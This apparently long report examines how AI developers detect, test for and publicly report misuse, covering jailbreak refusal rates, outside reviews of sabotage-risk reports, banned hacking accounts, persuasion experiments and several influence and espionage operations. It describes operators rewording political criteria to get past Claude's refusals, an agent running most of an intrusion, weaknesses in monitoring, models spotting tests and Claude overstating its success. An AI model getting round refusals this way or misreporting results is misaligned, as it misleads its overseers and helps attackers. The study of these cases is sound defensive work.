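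OpenAI also tests how well its safeguards hold. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves roughly one request in 12 that the model did not refuse. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts it considers high-risk more closely and has the model refuse a wider range of their requests. To identify those accounts, it needs evidence of what people do after release, so this safeguard depends partly on misuse investigations.

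### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI treats hacking as a danger to measure before release, but in April 2025 it stopped treating persuasion the same way. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. According to OpenAI, the first version, from late 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company graded each from "low" to "critical".

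OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three, covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Persuasion was no longer among them, nor was it among the new research categories, which covered risks that OpenAI wanted to study further. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, a summary of the change, the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

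OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI held that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. This is easy to follow for propaganda, which usually works slowly, existed long before AI, and does damage that people can sometimes undo.

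Critics thought OpenAI was giving up a commitment. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, was quoted in Fortune (2025). He thought OpenAI might stop treating persuasion as a core risk and instead treat it as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). I-COM also reports concern about a "race to the bottom" in safety standards.

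Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. Its test of influence operations was inconclusive, which supports OpenAI's view that this risk is hard to measure. But Anthropic learned that its models had improved quickly at running a simulated campaign, and because it has a written threshold, it must explain why the latest result doesn't count. OpenAI can still study persuasion, but no result would trigger anything under its April 2025 framework. The framework's other thresholds do have consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

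A persuasion test also may not have helped much with the operations that OpenAI has caught. In "Dark Clark", for example, ChatGPT mostly did office work, so a persuasiveness score would have had little relevance. A test might help more with operations in which a model holds live conversations with the targets.

### METR's outside reviews

Developers mostly run these evaluations themselves and decide what the results mean. An outside organisation can check their reasoning by reading the confidential version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times. Its reviews concern misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, rather than misuse by a customer. A similar review could cover tests of misuse.

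In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the report and promised to publish an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR added a statement about redactions, saying that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of passages they haven't seen.

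Readers of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) face the same difficulty. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

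METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Without the examples, readers have to trust METR about how much weaker the monitoring was.

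## What recorded misuse and internal tests each reveal

Testers can check only for misuse they have thought of. OpenAI learned how much this matters after June 2020, when it first let outside developers build products on its language model GPT-3. The company had studied influence operations for years and expected them to be a major form of misuse. It designed its rules and monitoring largely around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its coding model.

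OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3, and that their aims were much more varied than it had expected. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others had the model act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

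As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people behind earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. The evidence from later cases is less clear. In "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian group's long articles spread further than its short comments.

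Existing benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, weren't much help either. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many problems together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, or prompts unlike those real customers wrote. They also tended to leave out erotic content, which OpenAI had found often went along with misuse.

But OpenAI could count only the misuse it noticed. Spam and racist role play are recognizable from the text alone, while a propagandist's request may look like ordinary writing. The 2022 account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had overlooked other kinds of misuse, but weaker evidence that influence operations were rare.

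### Risks that developers foresee and harms that occur

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked for similar blind spots among developers in general. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. About 64,000 of the cards had a section on risks. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract each risk and assign it to one of seven categories, then classified 869 cases from the AI Incident Database the same way. They used the MIT Risk Repository for researchers' views. It lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, which its creators had already classified by hand.

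Malicious use made up about 4% of the risks in the model cards, 17% of those in the repository and 22% of the recorded incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the incidents. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%).

The difference between 17% and 22% may not mean much. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. In one of the most common mismatches, GPT-4o classified a risk as malicious use when people had put it in another category. The researchers point out that the categories overlap, so these weren't necessarily mistakes. But the same tendency could have raised the 22% figure for incidents, while the repository's 17% came from human labels.

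The gap between 4% and 22% is much larger, but it has other possible explanations. A model card may mention fraud once, no matter how many frauds follow, while the database can gain an entry for each one that reaches the news. The database also covers every kind of AI, including warehouse robots. About 85% of the risk sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

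The study suggests that many people who publish models give little thought to misuse. It is less informative about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ specialists to investigate misuse and test for it.

### A year of banned hacking accounts

Anthropic has published a more detailed study of its own users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through its automated safeguards and its investigators. It banned more accounts during the year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to show which techniques the user had tried. The sample therefore probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily or whom investigators had examined closely.

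The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

They added these components together, whereas a traditional formula multiplies them:

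risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

The traditional formula multiplies its components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, although a developer would want to catch that person early. Adding the components avoids this problem. The resulting score indicates how concerned defenders should be about an account, but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

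Most of the users wanted help preparing for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI for work such as writing malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one part of a compromised network to another.

Technical skill was a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker was in this study, although security teams have traditionally relied on it. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference that Anthropic attributes to AI doing technical work for the user.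 It also made little difference whether people used the ordinary chat interface or Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

The highest-risk users stood out for using Claude inside the victim's network, for example to steal passwords or find more accounts to take over. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement (moving from one system to another within a network) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, since asking for help inside a network is likely to add points for the model's contribution and for potential damage.

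Risk also depended on how attackers connected the steps. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. Its operators connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and built a system in which Claude ran the commands and chose what to do next. A list of techniques would not have shown this, because MITRE's catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack from one stage to the next.

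The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also treat each account as a separate actor, although some people have many accounts. The Bangladeshi propagandist in Anthropic's later report used 29. If attackers in this data also used many accounts, a few of them could shift the percentages.

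Anthropic changed several safeguards partly in response:

- It updated its classifiers to look for the techniques that high-risk users favoured.
- It began developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.
- On its most capable models, it introduced real-time blocking of requests for prohibited work such as ransomware or mass data theft.
- It began routing riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals.

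The study of banned users showed Anthropic which tasks attackers most often give to AI, and that its most dangerous users might look unremarkable, neither of which a capability test could have shown. But the study can't show what attackers will do with models they haven't had access to yet. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a simulated company network unaided is a better warning of future attacks, even though few of the banned users had asked for help with that stage of an attack.

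### How persuasive AI is when people are listening

AI is extremely persuasive in experiments, but the people in threat reports who use it for propaganda mostly fail to attract readers.

In the main experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026), people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI model or a person, then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of a group that had chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

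AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. When 43 of them returned after studying how the AI had beaten them, they reached 9.7.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and a better one than the number of accurate claims, which would suit a propagandist who doesn't need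 the claims to be true.

In another experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

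All of these people had agreed to join a paid study, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers note that persuasive skill doesn't guarantee a large audience, and that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a survey.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. The other two groups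 used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation raised it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation's was 0.36.

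The researchers chose basic income because it was easy to bring up in conversations about jobs and money, and because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot for everyone. By the end, 40% of the covert group still hadn't seen any mention of basic income.

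But limited exposure explains only part of the gap. The average effect on a group depends on how many people receive a message and how much it moves each of them:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Being assigned to the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot's argument, and Velez and colleagues estimated that hearing it had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those people. Multiplying 0.51 by 0.068 gives about 0.035, close to the overall result. Incomplete exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, but even among people who heard the argument, the effect was about a fifth as large as that of an open conversation.

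The covert messages contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The open conversation also came immediately before the final questions, whereas someone might have heard the covert argument weeks earlier. The effect was larger among people who had an opportunity to discuss basic income within the last day, although the researchers caution that they didn't assign people to this group at random.

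Longer or more frequent arguments might have worked better, but they would also have been easier to notice. Even the restrained version led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment also differs from most influence operations because it imitates an AI company that secretly instructs its own chatbot. A propagandist who uses Claude to write posts doesn't control what other people's chatbots tell them, so he has to find his audience somewhere else.

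### How operations find an audience

Most of the content in the influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 drew little or no real engagement. The operators could all use capable models, but they had very different ways of reaching people:

| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Where the operators distributed it | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets that imitated ordinary citizens | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
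| LKM | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Its own fake news sites and X accounts | Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, reports and testimony for the United Nations | About 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, news stories and social media posts | A local radio station, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

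The Russian operation reached more people because it already had a radio station, which the Wagner Group had reportedly set up in 2017. Anthropic found the widest real reach when state media distributed the content. Even so, one post that Claude had helped write for a Telegram channel linked to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, got only about 2,000 views.

These cases are weaker evidence than an experiment because Anthropic banned the operators, sometimes before they had time to build an audience. Anthropic says this was true of LKM. But LKM's sites were already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the agency had at least a few months to attract readers, and its thousands of articles weren't enough to build an audience.

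The experiments are more relevant when an operator already has someone's attention, as the people who impersonated the Iranian activist did. In another case from the same report, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur armed units, an effort that requires persuading only a few people. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies.

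A persuasion test gives developers some idea of what a model could do in a conversation, while recorded operations show how often propagandists get people into one. Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. An AI developer would need help from social media companies to measure this for an influence operation.

### How investigations and tests inform each other

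Investigators can give testers more realistic material. After its experience with GPT-3, OpenAI developed new ways to measure toxic output and new classifiers for content that broke its rules. It used both to improve the training data for later models.

Recorded cases of misuse also show what operators do after a model refuses. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator had Claude score the radio station's staff and recommend whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the criteria were political, the operator gave them neutral names and kept using them. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Both exchanges would have passed a test that stopped at the first refusal.

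Developers already try to reproduce some of this persistence. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes simulated conversations that follow the steps of an influence operation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. Testers could make the exercise harder by using the Russian operator's tactics, then check whether the model eventually produces a usable staff ranking.

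Recorded cases of misuse can also suggest tasks that testers might not think of. Besides the rankings, the Russian operator had Claude write job descriptions and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The internal reports in "Dark Clark" were similar office work.

Internal tests can also help investigators decide what to watch for. In April 2026, Anthropic reported its first test of whether models could plan and run an influence campaign on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards on, but with the safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half, although Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. After a result like this, investigators could reasonably start looking for campaigns that are more automated, even if they had not yet caught one. Anthropic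 takes a similar approach to hacking in Project Glasswing, where it studies the offensive abilities of its most capable model before releasing the model widely.

This exchange works less well when investigators and testers miss the same kinds of misuse. Investigators find the behaviour their detection systems are designed to catch, and testers who rely on past cases then build tests around that behaviour. OpenAI's early monitoring for GPT-3 had this weakness.

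The Kenyan operation shows how easily misuse records and internal tests could both miss a case. Its operator used the same method, and even the same template, to promote shops and politicians. A request for 50 cheerful posts about electricity prices looks much like one for 50 posts about a sale. Anthropic investigated only after OpenAI's tip about a repeat offender.

Suppose a similar operator has never been banned anywhere. He asks one company's model to translate real news articles and another's to fix the code for a website, then writes the political slogans himself. Both requests fall into what OpenAI calls the "gray zone", and a good model should fulfil them, so a refusal test would reveal no problem. The rest of the operation would take place on websites and social media, which OpenAI says threat actors typically combine with AI. Neither developer would have much reason to investigate,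 and the first person to notice might be a journalist who finds that several supposedly independent news sites have the same owner.

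## Whether outsiders can check a developer's account

Outsiders can often check what a threat report says about websites and posts, but they have to take the developer's word for what happened in the banned accounts. For example, a journalist can discover that several news sites have the same owner, but can't see what the owner asked a chatbot to do. In August 2026, OpenAI described a supposed Israeli think tank as the core of a Russian influence operation, and within two months reporters in several countries had confirmed much of the story and added to it. But outsiders have found it much harder to check Anthropic's November 2025 report on a largely automated spying campaign.

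### The International Burke Institute

The institute called itself an "expert community" and gave an address in Tel Aviv. It claimed on its website that the linguist Noam Chomsky and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama were among its experts. According to *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026), the institute's main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which it claimed measured the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries in seven areas, from the military to "cognitive sovereignty". The institute also published polemics about individual countries on its site, including one accusing President Macron's government of opening France like a safe and selling it off in parts.

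OpenAI found the institute while investigating AI-generated social media posts, many of which promoted the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some posts came from accounts with the institute's name and logo. Others came from what looked like ordinary users, who posted little else.

Only OpenAI could see that the people behind these posts wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide their origin. Its records also connected the institute to other propaganda. One operator wrote German posts for "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian. A reader might have noticed that some of these channels shared the institute's posts, but sharing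 posts doesn't prove a connection.

Anyone with a search engine could find the evidence on the website. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies. One, by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Another article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI linked to some of the originals and published screenshots, so a reader could compare them in a few minutes.

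These public clues made the institute look fraudulent, but they didn't show who ran it. People in many countries speak Slavic languages, and people can put plagiarised material on a website without any government's help. OpenAI's case for a Russian operation depended mainly on the prompts, but OpenAI didn't publish any of them.

### What reporters and Meta added

Reporters first contacted the experts listed on the institute's site. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) spoke to Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University for the Fortune article *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Aaronson said she had no connection with the institute, although its site offered one of her papers for download. Another author did not know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. Two of the listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the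 institute was founded.

Outsiders could check the institute's claimed affiliations without OpenAI's data. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt found that the institute had listed at least three more people who had never heard of it. They were current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works. She also noted that UNICEF had denied being a partner, though the website still claimed it was. In October, Šlerka reported another case, that of Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech city of Brno, who told him he had "no idea what this is about".

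Fortune also looked up the site in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found nothing published before October 2025. OpenAI had dated the articles in its sample from September 2025 onwards. The institute may have backdated some of them, or the archive may have missed them.

Not all of the coverage independently checked OpenAI's findings. Le Monde reported on the institute the day OpenAI published them and, according to The Jerusalem Post, based its report on them. Some articles also got the findings wrong. Fortune wrote that all 34 copied articles had false authors, but OpenAI had found this only for some. The summary above Brandt's article says ChatGPT helped build the institute, "complete with papers", but OpenAI had said its models generated neither the articles nor the country reports, so someone who read only the coverage could easily overestimate what AI did.

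Outsiders could also correct OpenAI, which had described the index as a way to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries. Šlerka reports that the index ranked the United States first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. Fourth place flatters Russia, but the hostility to the West is much easier to find in the country reports than at the top of the ranking.

OpenAI may also have rated the operation too low. It put the institute at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because most posts drew few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Šlerka found that the index and several of the institute's studies had reached reputable media and academic texts. The operation may therefore belong in Category Four, depending on which outlets used the material and how.

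Meta had its own records of the network. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says information from OpenAI led Meta to the network. Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators mainly targeted France and had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzals. About 200 accounts followed the pages, and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts.

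Meta also found activity that OpenAI hadn't reported. The operators had invented analysts and journalists for Instagram, using AI to make photographs of them and videos of them speaking to the camera. They had also uploaded fabricated papers by fictitious authors to real academic research sites, which was a bigger effort to deceive scholars than the copied articles suggested.

Meta traced the network to people in Russia. Its investigation began with OpenAI's information, so its conclusion isn't fully independent, but Meta had different evidence, including payments. Meta didn't explain what tied the accounts to Russia, so readers had only the two companies' word on this point. It did publish indicators on GitHub, which other investigators could use to look for the same operators on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

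### The denial and the leaked files

The institute responded a day after OpenAI's report, saying it "strongly rejects" Le Monde's claims. The Jerusalem Post quotes it as saying that it publishes original research and keeps an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". A library would be an innocent explanation for the copied articles, and many legitimate sites republish other people's work. But the article under Kate Howell's name was credited to the wrong person. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that after OpenAI pointed this out, the site credited it to Kate Hooper, one of its three authors.

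The statement also argued that other people's use of the institute's name or findings doesn't prove that those people cooperated with the institute or paid for it. That is true in general, but according to OpenAI, the institute's own Substack account posted replies that the operators had generated with ChatGPT. Outsiders could see the replies on Substack, but only OpenAI could match them to the people who wrote the prompts. Brandt points out that the statement is unsigned and that the institute names no founder or leader.

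OpenAI left open how the operators in Russia were connected to the few people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. Chat records may not contain the answer, because people can make such arrangements in person or by phone.

Journalists from VSquare, Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim investigated the institute together and found out more, using leaked documents. A Ukrainian account of their work, ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, reports that the documents show a budget of about $80,000 for the project's first six months, plus about 3 million roubles a month for content, accommodation and work with opinion leaders. The reporters linked the institute's founders to Alexei Martynov, whom the Estonian authorities suspected of hostile intelligence activity. One journalist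 who had spread the institute's material admitted taking cash for it, then tried to withdraw the admission.

*Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026), an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, describes invented "expert centers" as one of the newer tactics of Kremlin-linked operatives in Israel. It uses files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works on Doppelgänger, a long-running campaign known for copying the websites of real newspapers.

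The leaks strongly support OpenAI's attribution because they don't depend on OpenAI's records or Meta's. They are weaker evidence of what the operation achieved. The agency's files include a budget, which shows only planned spending, and a target that mainstream Israeli media would be discussing alternatives to Ukraine's president after two months' work, which is better evidence of the agency's ambitions than of its results. Meta was more cautious about who was responsible. It discussed Doppelgänger at length in the same report, but treated the Burke network as a separate case and didn't attribute it to the agency.

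Some of the public evidence has since disappeared. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) reports that the institute's website changed within hours of The Insider's investigation in October, with pictures of Ilya Gambashidze in boxer shorts replacing the country rankings. Gambashidze heads a Kremlin-linked disinformation operation. Anyone repeating OpenAI's check of the articles would then have needed saved copies, and OpenAI had given examples from its sample but no list of all 36. Developers could avoid this problem by archiving the pages they rely on and publishing a full list of them.

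### Brandt's argument for regular reports

Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks the case shows why AI developers should report on threats regularly. Social media companies made such reports routine over the past decade, and she argues that AI developers can now see activity that those companies and governments may miss. Regular reports would create a public record, give journalists and academics leads to follow, and help other companies act.

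The Burke case is good evidence for the second of these benefits. Once OpenAI had named the institute, a Czech reporter could ask a professor in Brno whether he worked for it. The case is weaker evidence for the third, because OpenAI gave Meta its information directly. OpenAI's earlier investigation of the "Stop News" campaign, in 2024, is better evidence. OpenAI began it after reviewing indicators in one of Meta's published threat reports, and could then search its own records for the operators, which nobody at Meta could have done.

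A developer could publish a report every three months and still leave out everything an outsider would need to confirm its findings.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic faced this complaint in November 2025, when it reported disrupting a spying campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic's main claim was that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work.

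Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as domains, network addresses or file fingerprints. Without them, organisations could not search their own systems for the attackers, and other investigators could not compare the campaign with Chinese groups they already followed. The attackers had relied largely on ordinary, widely available hacking tools, so critics doubted that defenders needed to do anything new.

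Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This was probably more useful to the known victims than a public list would have been. It didn't help an organisation whose break-in Anthropic had missed, or a reader trying to judge whether the report was right. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no logs to check either version against.

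Publishing indicators would have answered only part of the objection. If Anthropic had published the address of a server the attackers used, a company that found the address in its records would know that somebody had attacked it. But a command looks much the same to the victim whether a person or Claude issued it. Very fast activity might suggest automation, but hackers used automated scripts long before they had AI agents.

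The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what counts as work. In an attack with 1,000 commands, Claude might issue 950, while a person issues the other 50 and makes five decisions about which networks to enter and what to steal. AI did 95% of the work if every command counts equally, but much less if the decisions matter more than the commands. Server addresses would not help outsiders decide which measure is better.

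### What changed in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier for outsiders to check. For the Russian-speaking espionage operator, it names malware such as PowerChrome and GiftDrop, gives the handle "JackPoterz", and includes a section for indicators. Readers can also compare its account of one part of the campaign with Microsoft's July report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

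Anthropic also gives useful leads on criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One registered a domain imitating the French national police and used it for a shop selling stolen payment card records. An investigator could look up the domain and perhaps connect it to other crimes, but this wouldn't show that Claude had helped to build the shop.

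For its own cyber cases, the new report therefore largely addresses the complaint about indicators. But it covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it is little help to an organisation looking for traces of the earlier Chinese campaign.

Claims about how much of an attack AI carried out are still hard to check. Anthropic reports that an attacker in one of the ShinyHunters cases took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to accounts without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. It says AI agents did "nearly all of the work". The speed makes this claim believable, but the victims' records could confirm only the speed. Anthropic also reports that the methods of the November 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but outsiders could never properly examine that original campaign.

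Researchers can at least test whether attacks of this kind are possible. Anthropic notes that PentAGI, a publicly available set of tools for AI hacking agents, reproduces much of the system the attackers built. Anyone with a test network and a suitable model could try it. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 result, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network unaided, is also strong evidence that an AI can carry out most of an attack. But GPT-6.2 Astra is much newer than the model the attackers used in 2025, so this result doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage.

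### What makes a report checkable

Both cases suggest what a developer can include if it wants outsiders to be able to check its findings:

- **Public traces:** websites, posts or named people that anyone can examine without the developer's permission. Reporters made most of their progress on the Burke Institute this way.
- **Indicators:** especially ones that victims and other companies can search for in their own records.
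- **Stated confidence:** wording that separates what the developer knows from what it suspects. This doesn't prove anything, but it tells outsiders which conclusions most need checking.
- **Samples of output:** text or code that the model produced, so that others can compare it with what they find online.
- **An outside party with prior access:** someone who has seen the underlying records before publication and can report whether they support the developer's account.

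| | Burke Institute, August 2026 | Chinese espionage campaign, November 2025 | Russian-speaking espionage operator, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces | The website, the posts and the listed experts | Few, since Anthropic didn't name the targets | Microsoft's earlier report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks |
| Indicators | Channel names from OpenAI and a list from Meta | None | Malware names, a handle and technical indicators |
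| Stated confidence | "Very likely" from Russia, with the role of people in Israel undetermined | High confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it | "Consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
| Samples of output | Screenshots of posts, but no prompts | A description of the attack, but no logs | A description of the automated work, but no logs |
| Outside party with prior access | Meta received information, but OpenAI named no independent researcher | None named | None named |

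The Burke Institute case left the most public traces because an influence operation has to reach an audience. Spies try to leave none, and their victims often prefer to keep quiet, so review by an outside party matters most in espionage cases. Independent researchers have reviewed companies' nonpublic material before. The Stanford Internet Observatory examined Twitter's data before the company's takedowns became public, and METR has read unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports.

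A reviewer could test a claim that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of an attack, and would not have to publish any prompts to do so. The reviewer and Anthropic would first agree on what counts as a step in the attack. The reviewer would then draw steps at random from the complete logs and record whether a person or Claude carried out each one. If Claude's true share were 85%, its share in a sample of 200 steps would usually be within about five percentage points of that. Readers would then not have to take the number on trust, though they could still disagree about how much the few human decisions mattered.

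## Whether published cases show how common misuse is

Reporters confirmed much of what OpenAI had published about the Burke Institute, but they couldn't tell how many similar operations OpenAI had missed. A case study shows that a kind of misuse happened at least once, but even a hundred case studies can't establish its prevalence, which is how common it is among all users or conversations.

Published cases don't show how common misuse is, partly because developers choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse, but readers can't tell how many more ordinary ones it left out. Readers also don't know what share of misuse the developer catches, and to work out a rate they would need the total number of users or conversations. Scamming would be far more common if there were ten scammers among 1,000 users than if there were ten among 100 million.

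### How bans can double while misuse stays level

If nobody is banned by mistake, the number of accounts a developer bans for misuse depends on three quantities:

bans = users × share who misuse the model × share of those the developer catches

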